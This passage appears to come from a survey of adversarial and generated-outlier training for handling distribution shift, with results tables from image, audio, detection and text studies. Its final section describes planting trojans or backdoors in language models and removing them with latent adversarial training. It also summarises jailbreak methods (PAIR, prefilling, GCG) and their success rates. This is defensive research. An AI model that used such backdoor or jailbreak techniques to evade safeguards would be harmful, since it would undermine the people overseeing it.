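The feature penalty keeps labels plausible, but it also keeps the new images close to the old ones. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, add a term that pushes them away. Their method, M-ADA, trains an autoencoder *V* on the source data. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so its error indicates how far an image has moved from the source. The search then maximises

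$$L(\theta,x',y) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x'-V(x')\|^2$$

which favours images with unfamiliar pixels but familiar features. On digits, the extra term raised the measured distance between the source and the generated data from 0.032 to 0.078.

M-ADA also changes how the model is trained. It takes a trial step that lowers the loss on the source data, measures the loss of the resulting weights on the generated data, and updates the original weights to lower both losses. This favors changes learned from the source data that also help on other data.

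| Task | Plain training | Volpi and colleagues' method | M-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, average accuracy | 49.3% | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, highest severity, accuracy | 56.1% | 58.3% | 65.6% |
| Street scenes, trained on a highway at dawn, overlap | 18.7% | 19.7% | 22.3% |

Most of M-ADA's advantage on digits comes from the autoencoder term, which pushes generated data away from the source. Average accuracy was 55.4% without that term. Removing the feature penalty, which is meant to protect the labels, lowered accuracy by less than one point, to 58.7%. Too much distance can lower accuracy. It peaked with three generated datasets and fell when Qiao and colleagues added more, and it dropped slightly when β was too large.

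Qiao and colleagues developed a competing method, but their comparisons are a useful second test of the older one. In the original experiments, the older method improved the street-scene score by 4.7 to 7.3 points after training on the highway at dawn, in fog or in spring. In theirs, the same three gains were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Their plain network was much stronger, scoring 35.0% after training in spring, compared with 16.0% in the original. Part of the original gain may therefore have made up for weak training.

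Part of the remaining error comes from the network's normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, the usual kind, standardises features with a mean and spread estimated from the training data, and these no longer fit when the data shift. *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains small networks to choose these values for each input instead. Adding this to existing augmentation methods improved average results by 1.6% on digits, 2.7% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 6.3% on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

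### Can small perturbations prepare a network for larger shifts?

Explicit adversarial training changes inputs far too little to resemble fog or a new camera. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, give a theoretical reason why it might still help. If a shift moves every input by at most *r*, each shifted input is a slightly perturbed ordinary one. A network whose loss barely changes under any perturbation of that size should therefore do nearly as well after the shift.

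Their theorem makes this precise. Let ε bound the average change in loss when an attack can move each training input by up to 2*r*. With probability at least 1 − *q*, the gap between the loss on the worst such shift and the training loss is at most

$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of values in an input, *M* is the largest possible loss, and *D* is the largest total difference between two inputs. A more robust network has a smaller ε, and the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

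The bound is not useful for real images. Even if no two CIFAR-10 images differed by more than a tenth of the brightness range per value on average, *D* would be about 307. With *r* = 8/255, the exponent would exceed 600,000, and 50,000 training images could not bring the second term below *M*. Yi and colleagues also exclude distant shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels change. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the argument but does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

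Their experiments are more informative. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at the highest severity.

| Test images | Plain training | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 42.9% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| Changed contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
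| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on images with noise or pixelation, which disturb fine detail, but seriously reduced it on images with fog or changed contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and contrast changes rescale the adversarial perturbation. Another possible reason is that fog makes real differences between objects fainter, and the network has learned to ignore faint differences.

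The average gain also depends on the set-up. With images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, networks without pretraining reached 68.6% accuracy with plain training and 72.5% with ℓ∞ training, so the gain shrank from 16 points to 4. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 attack raised average accuracy under corruption from 15.0% to 36.3%, but the plainly trained network was suspiciously weak, classifying only 33.7% of brightness-shifted images correctly, compared with 74.0% of unaltered ones.

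Accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell as the adversarial perturbations used in training grew, because larger perturbations also reduced accuracy on clean images. The method used to combine robustness with clean accuracy also matters. In *Generalist++* (2025), standard adversarial training reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10 at the highest severity, and a new training scheme reached 77.8%.

Yi and colleagues mainly compare their method with plain training in their image tests. Ordinary augmentation, such as adding random noise, might also have helped on noisy images, so the results do not show that the adversarial search was necessary.

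### A test against ordinary augmentation

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, come closer to answering that question because their baseline already uses ordinary augmentation. They study a natural shift rather than a simulated one, training networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and testing them on recognising species in soundscapes from stationary microphones, which contain background noise and overlapping calls.

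During training, the method perturbs each spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, with a single FGSM step. One version of the attack raises the classification loss, and another changes the internal features as much as possible. The training loss penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed spectrograms. The method also perturbs the weights, so the results do not isolate the effect of perturbing the inputs.

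The score is average precision, averaged over species. It measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not. The table gives the mean over seven test sites.

| Network | Ordinary training with augmentation | Attack on features | Attack on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Adversarial generation improves accuracy on shifted data modestly but fairly consistently. The loss attack raised AudioProtoPNet's score from 0.25 to 0.32 at the noisiest site, but added nothing at the site where ordinary training already scored 0.68. The feature attack lowered ConvNeXt's score by 0.03 at one site.

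Heinrich and colleagues also estimated the size of the shift at each site. Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for the feature attack and 0.43 for the loss attack. Seven sites are too few to establish this pattern. The researchers chose the perturbation size using soundscapes from an eighth site, so the method benefited from some labelled shifted data.

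### When perturbations strengthen the wrong cue

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on a misleading feature, such as the water in the background when classifying birds. Earlier work described this as a general trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with shifts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how strongly the background agrees with the label, how easy each feature is to separate, and which norm limits the attack.

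The analysis uses a linear classifier with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that usually does. After this classifier is trained, the training data are perturbed against it, and a second classifier is trained on the result. The test data contain no link between background and label.

A simplified calculation illustrates why the conditions matter. Suppose the bird feature averages 2 in the direction of the correct class, while the background feature averages 3 when it agrees with the label and −3 when it does not. If the background agrees with the label in 75% of the examples, its average signal is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 reduces the bird's signal from 2 to 1.5 and the background's from 1.5 to 1.0. The background loses a larger share of its signal, so the second classifier should rely on it less. If the background agrees with the label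 in 95% of the examples, its signal falls from 2.7 to 2.2. The bird then loses the larger share, so the attack increases the classifier's reliance on the background.

The full analysis shows the same pattern. ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on the shifted data when the misleading link is moderate, or when it is strong but the bird is easier to separate than the background. They reduce it when the link is strong and the background is easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. Experiments that perturbed the data at every training step agreed with these results, but they used only synthetic data and linear classifiers. With real images, researchers can control the strength of the misleading link but cannot easily measure how separable the features are.

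### Accepting the blurred dog and rejecting the fox

A deployed system may need to label a blurred image of a dog correctly and also reject an image of a fox. These goals conflict when the fox is no farther from the training data than the dog is. For example, adversarial augmentation might move a dog's features by 4 units and keep the label "dog", while a pseudo-outlier method places an outlier 3 units away in the same direction and trains the network to reject it. Distance alone can't determine which target is right, so the network also needs information about which changes preserve the class.

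Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, look for that information without a generator, in real, unlabelled data collected where the classifier is used. These data, which they call "wild", contain a mixture of ordinary inputs, covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from unfamiliar classes.

An earlier method, WOODS, trains a detector to reject as much of the mixture as possible while accepting nearly all the labelled ID data. The easiest way to do this is to draw a tight boundary around the ID data, which leaves the blurred dogs outside. Training then raises their energy and lowers their class outputs, so the network stops labelling them correctly.

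SCONE, Bai and colleagues' method, adds a margin to the WOODS requirement that an ID input have an energy below 0. The energy must instead be below a negative number η, such as −10. Lower energy means larger class outputs, and shifted inputs near the ID input tend to have similarly large outputs.

They support this with a proposition for the two-class case. Suppose every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input of the same class, and the difference between the two outputs changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If η < −log 2 − *L*δ/2, the network classifies every shifted input correctly. With *L* = 4 and δ = 1, the condition is η < −2.69. The correct output then exceeds the other by more than 4 on ID inputs, and the shift can reduce that difference by at most 4.

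The proposition also includes the claim that the detector accepts these inputs, but this is trivially true. In the proof, the two outputs are equal and opposite, so the energy can never exceed −log 2, or about −0.69. A detector with its threshold at 0 would therefore accept every input, including every fox. Evidence that SCONE can do both tasks has to come from experiments.

In the main test, half of the wild data were CIFAR-10 images with added noise and a tenth were images of house numbers. Mixup, an ordinary augmentation method that blends pairs of training images and their labels, did not use the wild data.

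| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixup | 79.2% | 97.3% |
| Outlier exposure on the wild data | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| SCONE, η = −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

Outlier exposure detected almost every house number but halved the accuracy on noisy images, while Mixup improved that accuracy but made detection much worse. Two other methods designed for OOD generalisation also detected outliers less well than ordinary training did. SCONE improved on ordinary training in both accuracy and detection, but it detected fewer outliers than WOODS. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 65.3%, compared with 44.5% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was 27.1%, compared with 10.5%. The trade-off did not appear on handwritten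 digits, where the margin improved both measures.

Rejection training did little harm to accuracy when the outlier mixture contained no noisy images. In that setting, WOODS classified 76.4% of noisy test images correctly, slightly more than ordinary training did. Accuracy falls when training treats shifted images of known classes as outliers, and generated outliers that still show a known class carry the same risk.

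SCONE's advantage depends on training with the same kind of shift that appears in the test. The wild data contained the same kind of noise as the test data, and its outliers came from the same collection, so methods trained only on ID data had a harder task. When the wild data contained no noisy images, SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 76.5%, almost the same as that of WOODS.

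## What has been shown beyond image classification?

Some of the largest gains from generated outliers have been in object detection. Generated outliers have also helped to detect text on unexpected topics and abnormal video, though the gains vary greatly. For the behaviour of language models, the closest method is latent adversarial training, which is explicit adversarial training in a hidden layer and uses no pseudo-outliers.

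### Objects that a detector overlooks

During training, an object detector treats anything unlabeled as background, so one trained on cars and pedestrians learns to ignore a sheep on the road. Scoring the detector's boxes can't reveal the sheep if the detector never draws a box around it.

In tests by Du and colleagues, VOS, which samples outliers from the edge of each class in feature space, made object detectors better at telling unknown objects from known ones but hardly changed their performance on the known classes. One detector was trained on the 20 kinds of everyday object in PASCAL VOC and tested on OpenImages pictures that contain none of them. VOS lowered its FPR95 to 51.3%, from 58.7% with the energy score. For a detector trained on street scenes, VOS lowered FPR95 from 55.0% to 35.5%, slightly below the 37.1% reached by CSI, a self-supervised method.

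Training on real outliers did only slightly better than VOS in one comparison, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 88.7%. The choice of loss mattered more, as FPR95 on another test set rose from 47.5% to 65.3% when Du and colleagues assigned the sampled outliers to a reject class.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, put the outliers into the pictures instead, so that the detector also learns to find them. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps:

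1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items.
2. Use Stable Diffusion to paint one of them over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Check the result with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a text description.
4. Fine-tune a detector on the real and painted objects, with a reject class for the painted ones.

When prompted to replace a car with, for example, a penguin, Stable Diffusion sometimes generates another car, which would then be labeled an outlier. The third step found 1,307 such cars, and restoring the originals raised the detector's score on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. This step also tightens the bounding boxes and removes those where no new object appeared.

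The score is average precision, which is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and the final score is an average over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with text prompts only | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Grounding DINO with SynOE-OD | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |
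| DINO-DETR with SynOE-OD | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |

The best figures, 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, come from two different detectors. A fairer comparison is between the two versions of Grounding DINO, which still shows gains of 7 to 17 points. Some of this gain may come from fine-tuning on street scenes, which the prompted version did not have.

Detectors without a text prompt gained far more. The table gives average precision for a smaller DINO-DETR as the share of training pictures with painted outliers grows. "All" means every picture that Ilyas and colleagues altered.

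| Altered pictures used | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | Known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| A quarter | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| All | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% | 38.7% |

Training on a quarter of the outliers gave over 90% of the gain on each test set and lowered performance on the known classes by only 0.4 points. Training on all of them lowered performance mainly on classes that were both rare and often painted over, such as bicycles and trailers.

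Twenty of the 90 kinds of object that ChatGPT suggested also appear in the test sets. Leaving them out lowered DINO-DETR's scores by at most 1.5 points. It lowered Grounding DINO's score on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%, but leaving out 20 kinds that appear in no test set lowered it to 25.1%. The loss therefore seems to come from reduced variety, not from removing objects that appear in the tests. As with Dream-OOD, the outliers still depend on models trained on large collections of real pictures.

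Ilyas and colleagues also retrained VOS on their street scenes. Of the 557 unfamiliar objects in RoadObstacle, VOS found 16 and SynOE-OD found 474. An ordinary detector found 142 when every box it drew counted as an outlier. SynOE-OD also raised the most false alarms, 471, compared with 17 for VOS. VOS was not designed for this task, but a car needs a detector that can find unfamiliar obstacles.

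### Anomalies that an autoencoder copies too well

Anomaly detectors often use an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the anomaly score. An autoencoder trained only on normal data often reconstructs abnormal inputs well, although the score depends on it reconstructing them poorly.

Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, train a second network to find such inputs. For each normal input *x*, this generator produces noise Δ, and *x* + Δ becomes the pseudo-outlier. The generator and the autoencoder *F* take turns to lower their own losses, shown here without a constant factor:

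$$L_{\text{generator}} = \|F(x+\Delta)-(x+\Delta)\|^2-\lambda\|\Delta\|^2, \qquad L_F = \|F(x+\Delta)-x\|^2$$

The generator searches for strong noise that the autoencoder reproduces accurately. The autoencoder then learns to return the clean original, while still training on unaltered inputs.

Suppose a normal input is the single number 0, λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder at first copies every input. Noise of 2 gives the generator a loss of −0.4 and the autoencoder a loss of 4. Once the autoencoder has learned to return 0, its loss is zero and the generator's is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so the generator has to find different noise. If an anomaly with the value 2 appears after training, the autoencoder returns 0, and the anomaly can be detected from the large difference between input and output.

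The table compares this with ordinary training and with random noise at the best of three strengths. The first three rows cover surveillance video, where anomalies include bicycles among pedestrians. For CIFAR-10, one class at a time is treated as normal. The scores are AUROC, except for network traffic, where F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Data | No pseudo-outliers | Random noise | Learned noise |
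|---|---|---|---|
| Ped2 | 92.5% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Avenue | 81.5% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| ShanghaiTech | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Network traffic (F1) | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

Learned noise performed best in every comparison, but its lead over random noise was small except on CIFAR-10. The video figures are also the best of five runs, not averages.

The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret because Astrid and colleagues set λ to 10 there. If the autoencoder removes all the noise, the generator's loss is (1 − λ)‖Δ‖². Larger noise then raises the loss when λ = 0.1 but lowers it when λ = 10. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding the autoencoder's weaknesses.

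Astrid and colleagues call the training cooperative because both losses fell together. The training still fits the idea of implicit adversarial training well, since the generator's loss rewards inputs that the current autoencoder handles badly.

Pseudo-outliers based on knowledge of what anomalies look like can help more than those made with learned noise. An earlier method creates them by skipping video frames, so that people seem to move unnaturally fast. It reached 96.5% on Ped2, 84.7% on Avenue and 76.0% on ShanghaiTech. Frame skipping does not work for still images or network traffic.

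### Requests outside a chatbot's list

An intent classifier sorts chatbot requests into a fixed set of intents, such as "transfer money" or "report a lost card". A pseudo-outlier represents a request that fits none of them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) describes three ways to generate one: distorting phrases, mixing the features of two sentences, and sampling from a generative model. The survey also counts sentences borrowed from other datasets as pseudo-outliers, but these are real surrogate outliers, not generated ones.

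Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, used both mixed features and borrowed sentences. BERT, a pretrained language network, turns each request into 768 features. The method picks two requests with different intents and mixes their features *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>:

$$h_{\text{outlier}} = \theta h_1 + (1-\theta)h_2$$

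where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. A classifier with a reject class then trains on real requests, mixtures, and sentences from reviews and a question-answering collection.

The main test used CLINC150, which has 150 intents and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Zhan and colleagues treated a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known and the rest as outliers. The table gives accuracy, with "unknown" counted as one of the answers. The first row is for a network trained only on known intents, with a standard outlier detector added.

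| Training outliers | A quarter known | Half known | Three quarters known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate detector | 76.5% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Mixed features | 82.0% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Real sentences | 37.6% | 48.6% | 69.6% |
| Both | 88.4% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

Mixed features worked much better as outliers than real sentences did, probably because a film review does little to help a model recognise an unfamiliar banking request. But mixed features alone did worse than the separate detector when most intents were known. The best result in every column came from using mixed features and real sentences together.

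Some mixtures can lie very close to real requests. When θ is drawn uniformly, a fifth of mixtures take at least 90% of their features from one sentence. *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (2022) plots such mixtures and finds some inside the clusters of known intents. Rewriting has the same problem, because a replacement phrase may be a synonym of the original. The paper argues that training should not label these samples as certain outliers. Zhan and colleagues suspected that mixtures too close to real requests were also the reason accuracy on banking requests dropped sharply when they used 5,000 mixtures per batch instead of the usual 400.

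Mixing is still used in *DROID* (2025), which trains on about 500 mixtures and 500 real sentences per epoch, so it also depends on collected outliers.

### Outliers written by a language model

A language model can generate outliers as whole sentences, which the classifier processes from its first layer on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B, an open language model, to generate outliers for two classifiers, one that detects toxic online comments and one that detects harmful chatbot answers. For near OOD, the prompt includes examples of ID text. For far OOD, the model first generates a few examples and then generates more like them.

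Both classifiers are the smaller Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned with a reject class. The table gives FPR95. The second column shows the best of four scores, including energy, on a network trained without outliers.

| ID data and test outliers | No outliers | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments, film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
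| Comments, generated hate speech | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Harmful answers, maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers, other harms (first set) | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Harmful answers, other harms (second set) | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated text outliers worked as well as real ones on far OOD but clearly worse on near OOD. The real outliers had an unusual advantage because they came from the same collections as the test outliers. The generated ones had part of this advantage, since Abbas and colleagues prompted for the kind of text in each test. Such close imitation may not always be necessary, because in one experiment a detector trained on imitations of hate speech and maths problems detected programming problems with an FPR95 of zero.

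On the first set of other harms, accuracy on the classifier's normal task fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Real outliers also lowered it, to 73.5%, so the overlap between the categories is probably part of the cause. Using a separate network for detection avoids this drop because the original classifier is unchanged. In the test with film reviews, using a separate network also lowered FPR95 from 10.2% to 8.1%.

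Llama 3 writes the outliers before training begins, and the method does not search for the classifier's mistakes, so the outliers are hard only if the prompt specifies hard ones.

### Attacks on a language model's hidden layers

A developer may want to prevent failures that no one has found yet. For example, someone may have secretly trained a language model to produce nonsense after a certain keyword (a hidden trigger called a trojan or backdoor). Testers are unlikely to type the keyword, but a small change to the model's internal activations might put it in the same state as the keyword would.

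Latent adversarial training applies that push during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers *h* and later layers *g* and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

This is the same objective as in explicit adversarial training, again with PGD as the attack, except that δ perturbs a hidden layer's activations instead of the input. As with sampled feature vectors, some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible input.

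Casper and colleagues planted trojans in several networks, then trained them further on data without the triggers. They compared attacks on a hidden layer with attacks on the input and with random changes to that layer. For text, the input attack changed the vectors that represent the words.

- On ImageNet, hidden-layer attacks gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and resistance to both the trojans and 18 kinds of attack absent from training.
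- For a classifier of text about injuries, their advantage over input attacks was only about 1%, measured by the area under the trade-off curve.
- For Llama 2 7B, a text generator, they removed trojans better than input attacks with one training dataset and worse with another, although the trojans were the same.

In some runs on Llama 2, all three kinds of training strengthened the trojans. The results also depend on which layer the attack changes. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing ordinary and robust performance, but someone facing a truly unknown failure could not fully make that comparison.

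Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted attack that pushes the model's activations towards a specific harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse anyway. This requires examples of harmful answers, but not of jailbreaks, the prompts that attackers use to obtain them.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, prefilling starts the harmful answer for the model, and GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

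| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with attacks on word vectors and hidden layers | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The training also protected against attacks it didn't include, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 2.5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden-layer attack, because the version that used it also attacked the word vectors. On Llama 2, training with word-vector attacks but no hidden-layer ones cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the trained Llama 3 with some handwritten prompts.

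They report that the targeted attack also helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. However, training with the attack could leave ordinary answers worse than the same training without it. For one backdoor, the average reward for answers to prompts without the trigger was 2.64 before training, 3.08 after training with the attack, and 3.56 after training without it.

Researchers have since extended the method to other training data and tried to reduce the computation it requires. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire and an attack that pushes the model to agree with the undesirable ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes the attack on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons.
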